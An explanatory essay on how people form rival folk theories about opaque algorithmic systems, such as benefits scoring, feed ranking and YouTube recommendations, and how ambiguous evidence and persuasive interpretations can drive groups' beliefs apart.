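# Competing public interpretations of opaque AI authorities and the conflicts they produce

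## What an opaque AI authority is

An opaque AI authority is an AI or algorithmic system whose outputs people must obey, or widely defer to, without being able to follow the reasons for them. Such systems help allocate university places, score loan applicants, remove social media posts and answer questions about politics. When one does something that matters and nobody explains why, people tend to come up with their own explanations. Different groups often come up with different ones and argue over them.

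In an invented example, a woman who cleans offices part-time applies to renew her housing benefit. The city agency runs her file through scoring software, and a week later she gets a letter whose only explanation is that her claim did not meet the threshold for renewal. The tenants' group in her building thinks the city has tuned the software to save money, and points out that the council cut the housing budget in spring. Some of her neighbours think she must have hidden something, since the agency bought the software after a fraud scandal. Two programmers on her floor blame a botched data transfer, because a man upstairs who died in January got the same letter. Each group has a fact that supports its explanation, but none of these facts rules out the other explanations.

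The woman lacks a legible reason, one that the people affected can understand and check against the facts. "Your income in March was 40 euros over the limit" would be legible because she could check it against her March payslip. Instead, different groups in the building hold rival interpretations, which are incompatible accounts of why a system did the same thing. Each interpretation rests on a folk theory, an ordinary person's informal account of how the software works.

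### Power and deference

The agency's software has official power behind it, so the cleaner's money stops whether or not the cleaner believes the score. A law or contract also backs the output of systems that grade exams, make credit decisions or moderate posts on a platform. No law or contract requires anyone to accept a chatbot's verdict on whether a senator lied, so the chatbot becomes an authority only to the extent that people believe it.

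The two are harder to separate than they look. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) points out that most so-called decision tools only produce a recommendation, which somebody else may use or ignore. A caseworker with sixty files may rarely depart from the score, in which case the system has official power because she defers to it. The person who gets the decision letter cannot tell how much the caseworker added.

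Parcoursup, the national platform through which French school-leavers have applied to university since 2018, is a large real example. The state runs a matching algorithm, but universities and their departments set the academic criteria. Some rank candidates by hand, while others use their own local algorithms, and applicants often do not know which method is used. Tajouri and colleagues cite parents who complained that everyone hides behind the algorithm, and a 2019 survey in which 27 percent of students called the platform unfair.

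Chatbots are widely used, even though many people are wary of AI. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by early December 2026, according to OpenAI figures that Bloomberg reported and DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* relayed. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) found that 24 percent of U.S. adults used chatbots daily in February and 51 percent did not use them at all. In the same survey, 40 percent of adults expected AI to harm society and 59 percent distrusted AI companies, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026).

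Wariness about AI in general does not seem to stop people from taking its answers. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments in which people could consult an AI whose advice was usually wrong. The 3,132 participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*, as PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* reported. They could always answer "I don't know", but almost nobody with access to the AI's advice did. Mean confidence was 75.9 with the advice and 29.6 without it.

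When accuracy earned no reward, people with the AI also got fewer questions right than people without it, even though they answered more. Some of them must therefore have given up a right answer that they knew, or could have reached, for a wrong one. Rewarding accuracy helped somewhat, as people consulted the AI less, admitted ignorance a little more often and did better. Film trivia is a weak test because few people care about the answers, and people with a stake in the answer may well resist more. But the experiments do show people deferring to an AI that had no power over them and had not earned their trust.

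### Three sources of opacity

The standard account of why people cannot follow such systems comes from *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, a 2016 paper by the sociologist Jenna Burrell. She named three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical skill, and the nature of machine learning itself.

Secrecy is a familiar source of opacity. A company or state body withholds its method to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the result. Officials in Washington's public schools dismissed teachers partly on the scores of a proprietary model, and the teachers could find nobody to explain the scores. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher whose colleagues had lost their jobs, asked how anyone could justify rating people by a measure they could not explain.

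Lack of skill can leave people in the dark even when the method is public. Tajouri and colleagues give an example of a credit model that is interpretable by design, and it fits on one line:

score = −0.2 × income − 0.3 × credit history + 0.5 × recent defaults

The bank refuses anyone whose score exceeds a cut-off. A reader who knows what a coefficient is can easily see from the formula that defaults raise the score and income lowers it. Many loan applicants can't make sense of the formula, even though the bank has hidden nothing from them.

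With machine learning, experts face this difficulty too. Burrell's example is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person asked how to tell a 4 from a 9 would describe bars, loops and diagonals. The network does not divide the task into steps like that, so inspecting its internal numbers does not produce such a description. Müller (2020) makes the general point in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that even the people who program such a system cannot say for certain which regularities in the data it relies on, and that these change as new data and feedback come in.

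Publishing the method removes only one of the three obstacles, secrecy. If the Washington teachers had received the full formula, a statistician could at least have checked it for them. When people lack the skill to understand a published method, they also need someone to explain it, such as a journalist, a union adviser or a patient relative, and they have to trust that person. When the method is a large neural network, people would receive an immense table of numbers that nobody can read as reasons.

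Specialists can learn something about how such a network produces its outputs. One common method, LIME, makes many slight changes to a single applicant's data, records how the network's output shifts, and fits a simple model to the results. This model can indicate, for example, that past defaults counted most. But it describes the network's behaviour only for data close to that applicant's, and Tajouri and colleagues warn that it may not reflect the logic of the whole network. Outsiders with access can also run an audit, which systematically tests how a system behaves. An audit can establish that the benefits software refuses part-time workers more often than others with the same income without showing why.

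A single system can easily be opaque for all three reasons. In the cleaner's case, the vendor's contract might forbid disclosure, the caseworkers might be unable to understand the model even if they saw it, and the model might be a network that even its builders cannot explain.

### What a full explanation leaves open

Suppose that all of this opacity vanished. People could still disagree about whether a decision was right, and a loan refusal shows why.

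Tajouri and colleagues describe an applicant with a monthly income of 900 euros, a stable job and two recent defaults. A model estimates the risk that she will fail to repay, and the bank refuses anyone whose estimate lies above a cut-off. A technique called SHAP splits her estimate into contributions. It starts from 0.4, the model's average output. Her low income adds 0.2, the defaults add 0.3, and the stable job takes off 0.1:

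0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8

The result is above the cut-off, so the bank turns her down. This is an explanation, meaning an account of what caused the system's output. Even if it is complete and correct, she can raise points that more detail about the model's arithmetic would not answer. She can ask who chose the cut-off and why they set it at that level. She can also argue that her recent record should count for more, because the defaults came from a short illness and she has repaid everything on time since.

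She is asking for a justification, which is an account of why the output was the right one to act on. The bank might reply that the cut-off keeps people from taking on debts they cannot repay, that repayment statistics and regulatory guidelines support setting it at that level, and that applicants near the line can have their applications reviewed again. These reasons would answer her question even if she rejected all of them.

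American hospitals used an algorithm to identify patients for extra care, and it ranked them by their expected medical costs. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who examined it in 2019, could see what the algorithm predicted and from which data, but they could not tell from that alone whether cost was a fair stand-in for medical need. It was a poor one because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm ranked Black patients lower.

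Institutions often offer neither an explanation nor a justification. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) consider a bank that tells a rejected customer that "the algorithm outputted a 'no'". They compare this to telling a child "Because I said so", which is true but conveys only who is in charge.

They also argue that what counts as an explanation depends on what the asker needs to know. Someone could say that a car is red because it reflects light of a certain wavelength, or because the dealer had no other colour left. Both answers can be true, but only the second helps a friend who wonders why the owner gave up on blue. The quarrel in the cleaner's building is somewhat similar. The tenants' group wants to know about the council's motives, while the programmers want to know about the data, so a true answer to the programmers could leave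 the tenants' group as suspicious as before.

Justifications also have a weakness, because they can hide the real motive for a decision. Tajouri and colleagues imagine a firm whose software rejects every job applicant from outside one affluent neighbourhood. The firm says it likes to hire locally and support the community. Many people would accept that reason, but the actual motive may be to keep out poorer applicants or those from ethnic minorities. Someone who hears only the justification cannot tell whether it is the real motive, and so has good reason to want the explanation too.

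Some philosophers think this asks too much of machines. Müller reports an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that people may be applying a double standard, since human decision-makers often cannot explain their own decisions as fully as critics expect software to. The argument is reasonable when applied to explanation. Nobody can look inside a caseworker's head, and Besold and Uckelman themselves note that many people are good at inventing reasons after the fact. The argument is weaker against the demand for justification. A bank can say who set the cut-off and what it is for without understanding a network's internals. It does need some understanding of them to show that the output matches the policy in a particular applicant's case, and there the opacity of machine learning is a real obstacle. But when people ask about the policy itself, an institution does not answer them by citing the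 complexity of its model.

### From a missing reason to a dispute

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, gave the best-known political version of this worry in *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018). He wrote that AI might reach its goals yet be unable to explain to people why its actions were the best ones. He imagined asking a driverless car why it would spare one person and kill another, and getting the truthful answer "You would not understand". Müller draws the lesson that democratic decision-making faces a fundamental problem when people rely on a supposedly superior system that cannot explain its decisions.

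The system's supposed superiority matters because people lose nothing by overruling a bad system that gives no reasons. If the system has the better record, overruling it risks a worse decision, and the alternative is what Kissinger called "merely accepting the results". In a 2023 piece with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, he wrote that highly complex AI "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding". The Hannah Arendt Center's *The New Human Machine World* (2023) reproduces the passage.

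Kissinger's own history suggests that people do not go long without an explanation of the world. He lists religion, reason, history and ideology as the means by which successive ages explained it to themselves. He feared societies that could no longer interpret the world they live in, but the people in the cleaner's building have three interpretations and no way to choose between them.

These disputes tend to follow a common course. A system acts, and the reasons are missing or in a form that few people can use. People piece together accounts from whatever they can see, such as a budget cut, an old scandal, or a dead man's letter. Groups then adopt rival accounts and defend what began as one person's guess. The outcome depends partly on contestability, the practical ability of those affected to challenge a decision and get a reasoned response. It also depends on whether the agency accepts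 the ideal of public reason, which requires those who hold public power to justify it with reasons that citizens with different moral outlooks could accept.

In the cleaner's city, an auditor might obtain the logs and find the botched transfer, which would settle the dispute if the tenants' group trusts the auditor. The agency might instead suppress the dispute by sealing the records under the vendor's confidentiality clause and restoring the cleaner's benefit on condition that she drops the complaint. Or it might do nothing at first and quietly replace the software two years later, leaving the building's residents with three different accounts of what the old software was doing.

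## How people form theories about a system they cannot see

Folk theories usually start when something does not go as expected. The cleaner's neighbours began theorising only after her letter came, but on social media the trigger can be much smaller. *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018) describes a Facebook user whose boyfriend mentioned that he had never seen a certain post. He said that Facebook filters posts by how often you like someone's posts, which he had learned from Reddit. This convinced the participant, who had suspected something similar since high school after noticing that strangers' posts turned up when a friend had commented on them. The participant had also talked about it with friends and watched what happened after liking and commenting on things.

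This case shows most of the process. An expectation fails, the person looks for a cause, someone else suggests one, and the person checks it roughly against experience and then changes what they do. The steps can come in a different order. Another participant, a student who had recently come to the United States from India, was posting photos on Instagram to show friends at home what life in the United States was like, but got little response. While looking up a soccer tournament, the student noticed that search results seemed to depend on hashtags. Photos with hashtags then got more attention, and from the right people, so the student concluded that hashtags mainly determine who sees a post.

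This theory may well be wrong. The student only compared photos from before and after the change, and gaining followers could have produced the same rise. But the theory worked for the student's purposes, and DeVito and colleagues call such theories "good enough".

### Ten theories about one feed

People who do not know that an algorithm filters their feeds find other explanations for missing posts. Eslami and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, showed Facebook users the posts that the site had left out of their feeds. Users were most upset about missing posts from close friends and family, and they had often read a social meaning into the absence, as the quotation in the title illustrates. Two to six months later, most were about as satisfied with their feeds as before, but they used Facebook more actively and felt more in control of it.

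For *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), Eslami and colleagues interviewed a varied but non-random group of 40 Facebook users about how they thought the feed worked. The interviews produced ten theories. Fewer than half of the users had known that an algorithm was involved, according to Quartz's *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing "folk theories"*. The researchers had built a tool, FeedVis, that put a person's feed next to everything their friends had posted and showed how often each friend appeared. With these hints, which the researchers call "seams", even people who had just learned about the algorithm could quickly form theories about it.

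| Theory | What its holders believed |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | The more you interact with someone, the more of their posts you see |
| Global popularity | Posts with more likes and comments reach more people |
| Format | Facebook favours some kinds of post, such as plain text over photos and videos |
| Narcissus | You see more of people who are like you, such as members of the same rugby group |
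| Original content | A photo you upload travels further than one you share from another page |
| Control panel | Your settings and the posts you hide shape the feed |
| Loud and quiet friends | Friends who post constantly crowd out the others |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook is all-seeing and unknowable, and can tell your politics |
| Fresh blood | New friends get extra exposure |
| Randomness | Facebook picks some of a friend's posts at random |

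The researchers then asked participants how they would change what appeared in their feeds. Participants based their plans only on the personal engagement and control panel theories, since someone who wants to see more of a cousin can like her posts but can't make her a new friend. Eight of the 40 couldn't think of anything to do. One woman said that if Facebook explained what to do, she would do it.

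The hints clearly helped people form theories, but the researchers could not check whether those theories were correct because Facebook did not disclose its algorithm.

People act on their theories, and the feed responds to what they do. Bucher (2016), drawing on tweets and interviews with 25 ordinary Facebook users, uses the term "algorithmic imaginary" for the ways people think about what algorithms are, what they should be and how they work. She argues that these beliefs help shape the algorithm itself. One participant in the ten-theories study usually hid a post after liking it, to avoid hearing about the subject all the time. An algorithm that learns from likes and hides would get a very odd record of that person's tastes, and the person would then form their next theory from the resulting feed.

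### Where the pieces come from

DeVito and colleagues asked 28 people aged 19 to 25, all from around one American university, to lay out on cards what they thought decided who saw a post. Of these, 89 percent drew on the platform itself, and half combined this with outside sources such as friends and magazines. One participant, an exchange student from Singapore, ruled out location as a factor on Instagram because friends in the United States got no priority over friends at home. Another reasoned that the content of posts must count, since Facebook lets people hide certain kinds of post. A third argued that celebrities come first because they make Instagram money.

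Most people were not very attached to their theories. When the interviewers introduced cards with new factors, the researchers classed 17 of the 28 participants' theories as malleable. One of these participants tripled the number of factors in their theory. Eight participants defended rigid theories, including one who rejected every new card and trusted only personal observation. The rigid theorists tended to rely on what they had seen on the platform, with little input from other people. Group loyalty may have played little part because these were young people discussing who sees their holiday photos, and none of them had to defend a theory in front of allies.

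A theory that works can fail when the platform changes. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, imagines a closeted queer woman who relies on a local queer group on Facebook but also keeps in touch there with her intolerant family. She decides that Facebook sends posts to people with matching interests, so she loads her queer posts with tags that would never interest her relatives. This works for a month, until Facebook changes something. Platforms give few signs of such changes, so she has to notice that something is different before she can revise her theory. In a seven-week study of 25 LGBTQ+ users, DeVito found that people's adaptation depended on how sophisticated their theorising was and on their existing relationship with the platform. DeVito counted any change a user perceived, real or not, because people adapt to both.

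People can even theorise about an algorithm that does not exist yet. In February 2016 BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter was about to replace its newest-first timeline with one that an algorithm would rank by relevance. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017), in *Algorithms ruin everything*, call the report false. They collected 102,827 tweets from the five-day protest under the hashtag #RIPTwitter and classified about 10,000 of them by hand. Of those, 68 percent were negative, fewer than 1 percent were positive, and about 23 percent contained a theory about the algorithm. About seven in ten of the theories were vague predictions that it would ruin things, abolish the timeline or turn Twitter into Facebook. In the rest, users named a criterion, such as popularity or whatever Twitter wanted people to see.

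More specific theories tended to come with more specific complaints. People who accused Twitter of a cash grab, for example, mostly thought the feed would show what suited Twitter. DeVito and colleagues treat the theories as frames that shape the reactions. But their data fit the reverse about as well, since someone who already thinks a company is greedy may pick a theory to match.

### When people can predict an algorithm

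None of these studies could establish whether a theory was right. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* by building the algorithms themselves. They registered their hypothesis in advance, recruited 1,250 people in the United States and assigned each to one of 25 feed-ranking algorithms.

Each participant first looked at a feed of political posts from Twitter/X, with posts the algorithm ranked high at the top and posts it ranked very low at the bottom. They got no other information about the algorithm. They then practised on pairs of new posts, guessing which one the algorithm would rank higher and learning after each guess whether they were right. In the final test they did the same without feedback, and random guessing would score 50 percent.

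The researchers predicted that people would succeed only if an algorithm met three criteria together:

- **Available:** the concept behind the ranking comes readily to mind. Likes are available because every post displays them, while hardly anyone thinks of counting commas.
- **Compact:** people can hold the concept in mind as one idea. Likes, views and reposts merge easily into "engagement", but engagement minus toxicity plus recency does not merge into anything.
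- **Aligned:** people who apply the concept themselves get the same results as the algorithm. An error-prone algorithm fails here, and so does one that ranks by something people disagree about, such as humour.

The results fit the prediction well. Accuracy averaged 85 percent for the five algorithms that met all three criteria and 54 percent for the other twenty. The lowest accuracy among the five was 79.6 percent, and the highest among the twenty was 61.6 percent. In the statistical model, meeting only one or two of the criteria did not significantly improve accuracy.

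An algorithm's technical complexity was a poor guide to whether people could predict its rankings. One of the five predictable algorithms used a deep learning model to rank posts by severe toxicity, and two others used GPT-4o, a language model, to score writing quality and how factual a post sounded. Nobody could follow the calculations inside these models, but people could see what kind of post ended up at the top. Almost nobody could predict a ranking by the share of commas in a post's punctuation, even though it requires only counting. Almost everyone also failed to predict an algorithm that switched between favouring good and bad writing depending on a post's likes.

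Part of this result is close to true by definition. If "aligned" means that people applying the concept agree with the algorithm, then people who have found the concept will predict well. The more informative result is that participants had trouble finding the concept. Those who described the algorithm completely correctly scored 97.5 percent, but only 133 of the 1,250 participants came close to a correct description, and 125 of those had one of the five predictable algorithms.

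The results also do not show that people can predict the feeds they actually use. Popowski and colleagues used only political posts, chose pairs that the algorithm ranked far apart, kept each algorithm fixed, and did not personalize the feeds to participants. They expect that many commercial feeds would fail the test of compactness.

The wrong answers may matter more for public disputes. Among participants whose algorithm ignored engagement, 44 percent thought that it used engagement, and 17 percent wrongly thought that partisan leaning played a part. Some of these mistakes reflected real patterns in the feed. In this set of posts, ranking by writing quality and ranking by how left-wing a post was gave the same order for 71 percent of pairs. Someone whose feed was ranked by writing quality could therefore notice that left-wing posts tended to appear higher and wrongly conclude that the algorithm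 ranked posts by their politics. One participant scored 87 percent by always putting the shorter post on top, although her algorithm did not use length.

When practice questions contradicted a simple theory, more than 50 participants added factors to it instead of starting again. One of them ended up with a theory based on views, retweets, date and whether the post was about Trump or Biden, but did not explain how these combined. Such a theory predicts very little, and Popowski and colleagues point out that it is almost impossible to disprove, because some combination of the factors would explain nearly any result.

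### From hunch to common knowledge

People who earn their living from a feed need to share their theories about how it works. Sophie Bishop, a researcher in digital media, spent three years following British beauty vloggers and interviewed ten of them. In *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip* (2019), she defines algorithmic gossip as theories and strategies about recommender algorithms that people develop and share with one another to stay visible and earn a steady income. One vlogger got most of her information from "disgruntled friends and acquaintances" because YouTube usually said nothing was wrong. Such gossip leads vloggers, for example, to upload often and stick to conventionally feminine beauty content.

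Organisations can also collect this kind of gossip. The Internet Creators Guild, a membership organisation for full-time creators, compiled members' observations into a log of suspected platform changes, none of which YouTube had confirmed. Membership cost between 75 and 500 dollars a year. A lifestyle vlogger who could not afford it when she was a student told Bishop that she knew nothing about algorithm changes.

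Some people also make money by explaining opaque systems. Bishop's *Algorithmic experts* (2020) studies two Americans who built careers on explaining YouTube's algorithm. Matthew Patrick ran a consulting business and a gaming channel with 11 million subscribers, and Matthew Gielen made his name with a 2016 article on "reverse engineering" the algorithm. Bishop finds that their advice mostly teaches creators to do what suits YouTube's business, although both men present themselves as adversaries uncovering what the company hides. She calls their product algorithmic lore, a mix of experimental data, theory and assumptions that they turn into a story. They tend to tell that story with more certainty than the data support, since a consultant who admitted that nobody can tell why a video failed would have little advice to sell.

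By the time a theory reaches the general public, few people know where it came from. In *Four Theses on Algorithmic Folklore*, de Seta (2026) argues that such folklore fills the gap when a technology spreads faster than the knowledge needed to understand it. Early users of image generators noticed, correctly, that the programs were bad at drawing hands. Jokes and memes spread the observation, and then a story circulated that criminals were wearing false fingers so that courts would dismiss surveillance footage as AI-generated. The photo in the story showed an artwork from 2016. In 2024, when the Princess of Wales released a family photograph with minor edits, people pointed to her son's fingers as suspicious, which fed conspiracy theories about the royal family.

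Experts have their own folklore. Computer scientists have long told a story about an army neural network that seemed to recognise tanks but had only learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The writer Gwern Branwen found dozens of versions of the story, going back to at least 1992, and no sign that it happened.

Groups also use shared theories to decide what to do. A member who doubts the group's theory is then also refusing to help, so disagreement becomes a practical problem. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, report work by Zhao (2025) on Chinese social media users who worked together to make posts more visible. Conflicting theories about the algorithm led to power struggles within the groups and made it harder for them to keep cooperating.

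### Mistakes that work and faults that are real

One can view folk theories as errors that better information should correct, and there are good reasons to do so. People who blamed their friends for Facebook's filtering were wrong about something that mattered to them, and learning the truth gave them more control. In the 2026 experiment, people with a completely wrong theory scored 55 percent, hardly better than chance.

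A theory can be wrong about the mechanism and still be useful. A classic example, which Quartz retells, comes from Willett Kempton's 1986 study of home thermostats. A thermostat works more like a switch than a tap, turning the heating on and off to hold a temperature. Some people think of it as a tap and believe that turning it further makes the heat flow faster, yet people with this theory sometimes used less energy.

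Users also see things that designers may miss. Perry and Ammari interviewed 16 drivers of semi-autonomous cars, who spoke of their cars "seeing" and becoming overwhelmed. One said that his car tried to stop at the crest of a hill because it could not see that the road went on. Another said that his had swerved for a deer but would drive straight through large boxes. The drivers could not check what the software detected, so "could not see" is a guess. But an engineer can test the braking at the crest of the hill, and a complaint about it deserves attention even if the driver's explanation is wrong. The same is true of complaints from creators who believe that a platform is hiding their posts.

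This tolerance can go too far. Facebook denies the widespread belief that it listens through people's phones to choose advertisements, but de Seta concludes that investigations eventually confirmed it. The evidence de Seta cites includes reports that contractors transcribed users' audio and that a partner company offered ad targeting based on microphone data. This evidence gives good grounds for suspicion, but it does not show that Facebook chooses advertisements by listening to conversations.

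### Telling a good theory from a bad one

When results vary a lot by chance, a run of successes is weak evidence that a technique works. Suppose that 100 creators each add a useless hashtag to ten videos, and that every video has an even chance of beating its creator's usual number of views. About 17 creators will see at least seven of their ten videos do better. Those 17 have a reason to recommend the hashtag, and the other 83 probably won't mention it. If each creator tried it on 30 videos, only about two would see at least 70 percent of them do better. Something like this may explain why TikTok users believed that #xyzbca, a meaningless hashtag, would boost their videos. De Seta counts about 30 million videos with the hashtag, which shows that the belief is popular but is little evidence that the hashtag works.

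Creators also tend to change their methods after a bad week. An unusually bad week is likely to be followed by a better one whatever they do, so a change can seem to work when it had no effect. For a fairer test, a creator could toss a coin to decide which videos get the hashtag, and record the failures as well as the successes. The creator would also need to repeat the test from time to time, since the platform may have changed.

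A long record of correct predictions can't show which of two theories is right if both predict the same thing. In the posts that Popowski and colleagues compared, ranking by likes and ranking by retweets gave the same order for every pair. A person could have watched that feed for a year without learning which of the two it used. To find out, they would need to see where it ranked a post with many likes and few retweets. A good theory therefore has to predict some result that its rivals rule out, and a list of vague factors doesn't do this.

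The theories in the cleaner's building could pass this test, at least in principle. If the city tuned the software to save money, refusals should have risen generally after the spring budget cut. If a data transfer went wrong, refusals should cluster among the files that the agency moved at the same time as hers and the dead man's. A single letter fits both theories, and the residents do not have the agency's monthly refusal figures, which might rule one out.

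## How the same evidence can drive groups apart

More evidence sometimes settles a quarrel like the one between the residents of the cleaner's building. But people often interpret new evidence based on what they already believe, so two groups can watch the same events and end up further apart. Economists have modelled two ways this can happen. People may misread unclear evidence on their own, or someone with an interest in the matter may give them an interpretation.

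### Bayes' rule in odds form

Both models start from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a belief when evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A belief of 60 percent means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the residents disagree about whether the benefits software is biased against part-time workers. An audit result that is twice as likely if the software is biased as if it is fair has a ratio of 2. Someone who was 60 percent confident that the software is biased (odds of 1.5) becomes 75 percent confident (odds of 3). A result that is twice as likely if the software is fair has a ratio of one half, and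 lowers the same person's confidence from 60 to 43 percent (odds of 0.75).

Plenty of evidence is as likely with fair software as with biased software. Examples might be a decision letter that arrives two weeks late, or a neighbour who gets a refusal and doesn't want to discuss the details. The likelihood ratio for such evidence is 1, so it should not change the odds that the software is biased.

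Two groups that follow this rule and agree on the ratios will eventually agree on the answer too, as long as clear evidence keeps arriving and neither started out completely certain.

### Counting a guess as evidence

*Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) changes one part of this account. It assumes that people use their current beliefs to decide what an unclear signal probably means, then remember that interpretation as if they had observed it, rather than remembering that the signal was unclear. Their beliefs therefore count twice, once when they interpret the signal and again when they add the interpretation to their evidence, which the paper calls "double updating".

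Suppose the tenants' group starts 60 percent sure that the software is biased, and the programmers start at 40 percent. Both groups see three ambiguous signals, then a clear signal of bias and a clear signal of fairness. A clear signal of bias doubles the odds that the software is biased, and a clear signal of fairness halves them. The tenants' group treats each ambiguous signal as a sign of bias and doubles its odds, while the programmers treat each one as a sign of fairness and halve theirs. The last column shows the estimates of a careful resident who starts at 60 percent and ignores the ambiguous signals.

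| Stage | Tenants' group | Programmers | Careful resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| After three ambiguous signals | 92% | 8% | 60% |
| After a clear signal of bias | 96% | 14% | 75% |
| After a clear signal of fairness | 92% | 8% | 60% |

For the tenants' group, the three ambiguous signals raise the odds from 1.5 to 3, 6 and then 12, a probability of 92 percent. For the programmers, the same signals lower the odds from two thirds to one twelfth, or 8 percent. The two clear signals cancel each other out. The gap between the groups has grown from 20 percentage points to 84, although the evidence favoured neither side.

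The order of the signals also matters. Suppose the clear signal of fairness comes first. It cuts the tenants' odds of bias to 0.75, a probability of 43 percent, so they now lean towards fairness and read the three ambiguous signals that way. After the clear signal of bias, the tenants end at 16 percent and the programmers at 8, so the same five signals now lead the groups to nearly agree that the software is fair. If the clear signal of bias had come first, the groups would have ended at 92 and 84 percent, nearly agreeing that it is biased. An early clear signal can bring people together, but they may well agree on the wrong answer.

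Interpreting an unclear signal according to one's current belief can be reasonable. A tenant who must decide today whether to appeal has to guess what the letter means, and their current belief is the best guide available. Fryer and colleagues prove that this policy is close to the best possible for someone who cares mostly about getting the present case right. The harm comes later, when the person treats the guess as new evidence. People who can wait would do better to interpret unclear signals at random for a while before trusting their own leanings.

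### How much ambiguity it takes

This habit can stop people from learning when enough signals are ambiguous. Suppose 25 of every 100 signals are ambiguous, and the clear ones point to the truth two times out of three. Of the 75 clear signals, about 50 point to the truth and 25 point away from it. Someone who leans the wrong way adds the 25 ambiguous signals to the 25 misleading ones and arrives at a tie, 50 against 50.

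If fewer than a quarter of the signals are ambiguous, everyone eventually finds the truth. Above a quarter, Fryer and colleagues prove that two people with opposite leanings can watch the same signals forever and each become more and more certain of opposite answers. This becomes more likely as the share of ambiguous signals rises. The threshold is (p − ½) / p, where p is the probability that a clear signal is right, which gives a quarter when p is ⅔. Even if clear signals were always right, people could stay wrong once more than half of all signals were ambiguous.

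Fryer and colleagues also consider a version where the signals are numbers, such as estimates of how much more often the software refuses part-time workers. People adjust each estimate towards what they expected, then average the adjusted estimate into their belief. If the initial belief is about as precise as a single estimate, it keeps half of the total weight forever, while the first estimate ends up with a sixth and the second with a twelfth. Someone applying Bayes' rule correctly would give every estimate the same weight, and the initial belief's weight would shrink towards zero. In this version, first impressions are very hard to undo, and people who start from different beliefs never fully agree.

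### The experiment with research summaries

To test the model, Fryer and colleagues recruited 608 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants first said whether they thought human activity causes rising temperatures, on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read six short summaries of published research, rated what each one was evidence for, and answered the first question again. They did the same for the question of whether the death penalty deters murder. On each topic, readers in a pilot study had rated two summaries as clearly for, two as clearly against and two as in between.

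People's readings of the summaries leaned toward their own beliefs. The average reading differed by 0.8 standard deviations between the two ends of the belief scale. This is a modest difference in points. For summaries supporting human-caused warming, the two extremes differed by about 2 points on a scale where the average rating was 5.4, so most people agreed on which side a summary supported.

The bias was also about as large for the clear summaries as for the unclear ones. That does not fit well with a model in which people interpret only the unclear signals, although Fryer and colleagues caution that the size of the bias is hard to compare across different parts of the scale.

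The evidence for polarisation is weaker than it first appears. Fryer and colleagues report that more than half of the participants moved further from the average belief on at least one of the two topics, but the share was 33 percent for each topic alone. Some of this movement could be noise, since people rarely give exactly the same number when they answer a question twice, and the experiment had no group that answered twice without reading anything. The spread of opinion grew significantly for climate change but not for the death penalty.

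In one result that goes against the model, people exaggerated evidence that agreed with them but read opposing evidence fairly accurately. If this holds up in larger samples, people don't process evidence the way the model assumes, but groups could still drift apart because each side would overrate the evidence that supports it.

### Persuasion by interpretation

In disputes about opaque systems, activists, company spokespeople and consultants often offer people a ready-made interpretation of the evidence. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies persuaders who only tell people how to interpret facts that everyone already has.

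They assume that a listener adopts whichever account makes the known facts most likely, given what the listener believed beforehand. They call this likelihood the account's fit. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the city tuned the software to save money, and then learns that refusals jumped in April. The fit of any account of the jump is:

fit = 0.3 × (chance of the jump if the city tuned it) + 0.7 × (chance of the jump if it did not)

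By Bayes' rule, his new belief that the city tuned the software is 0.3 times the chance of the jump if it did, divided by the fit. That chance cannot be more than 1, which gives an upper limit:

new belief ≤ prior belief / fit

Suppose the resident's own first explanation of the jump in refusals has a fit of 0.5. An organiser from the tenants' group tells him that refusals jump like this only when a city tunes its software. Her account makes the jump certain if the city did so and impossible otherwise, so its fit is only 0.3, the probability he already gave to tuning, and he finds it less convincing than his own explanation. To persuade him, she needs an account with a fit of at least 0.5. Her best option is to say that the jump was certain if the city tuned the software and had a 29 percent chance of happening if it did not. His belief that the city tuned the software then rises to 0.3 /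 0.5, or 60 percent, and no account he would accept can raise it further.

This limit protects him only if he can already explain the facts fairly well. If the jump had baffled him, and his own explanation had a fit of only 0.25, he would have adopted the organiser's extreme account, which had a fit of 0.3, and become certain that the city did it. Persuaders therefore have the most influence when events are surprising, and they will probably have a lot of it when an opaque system often does things its users cannot explain.

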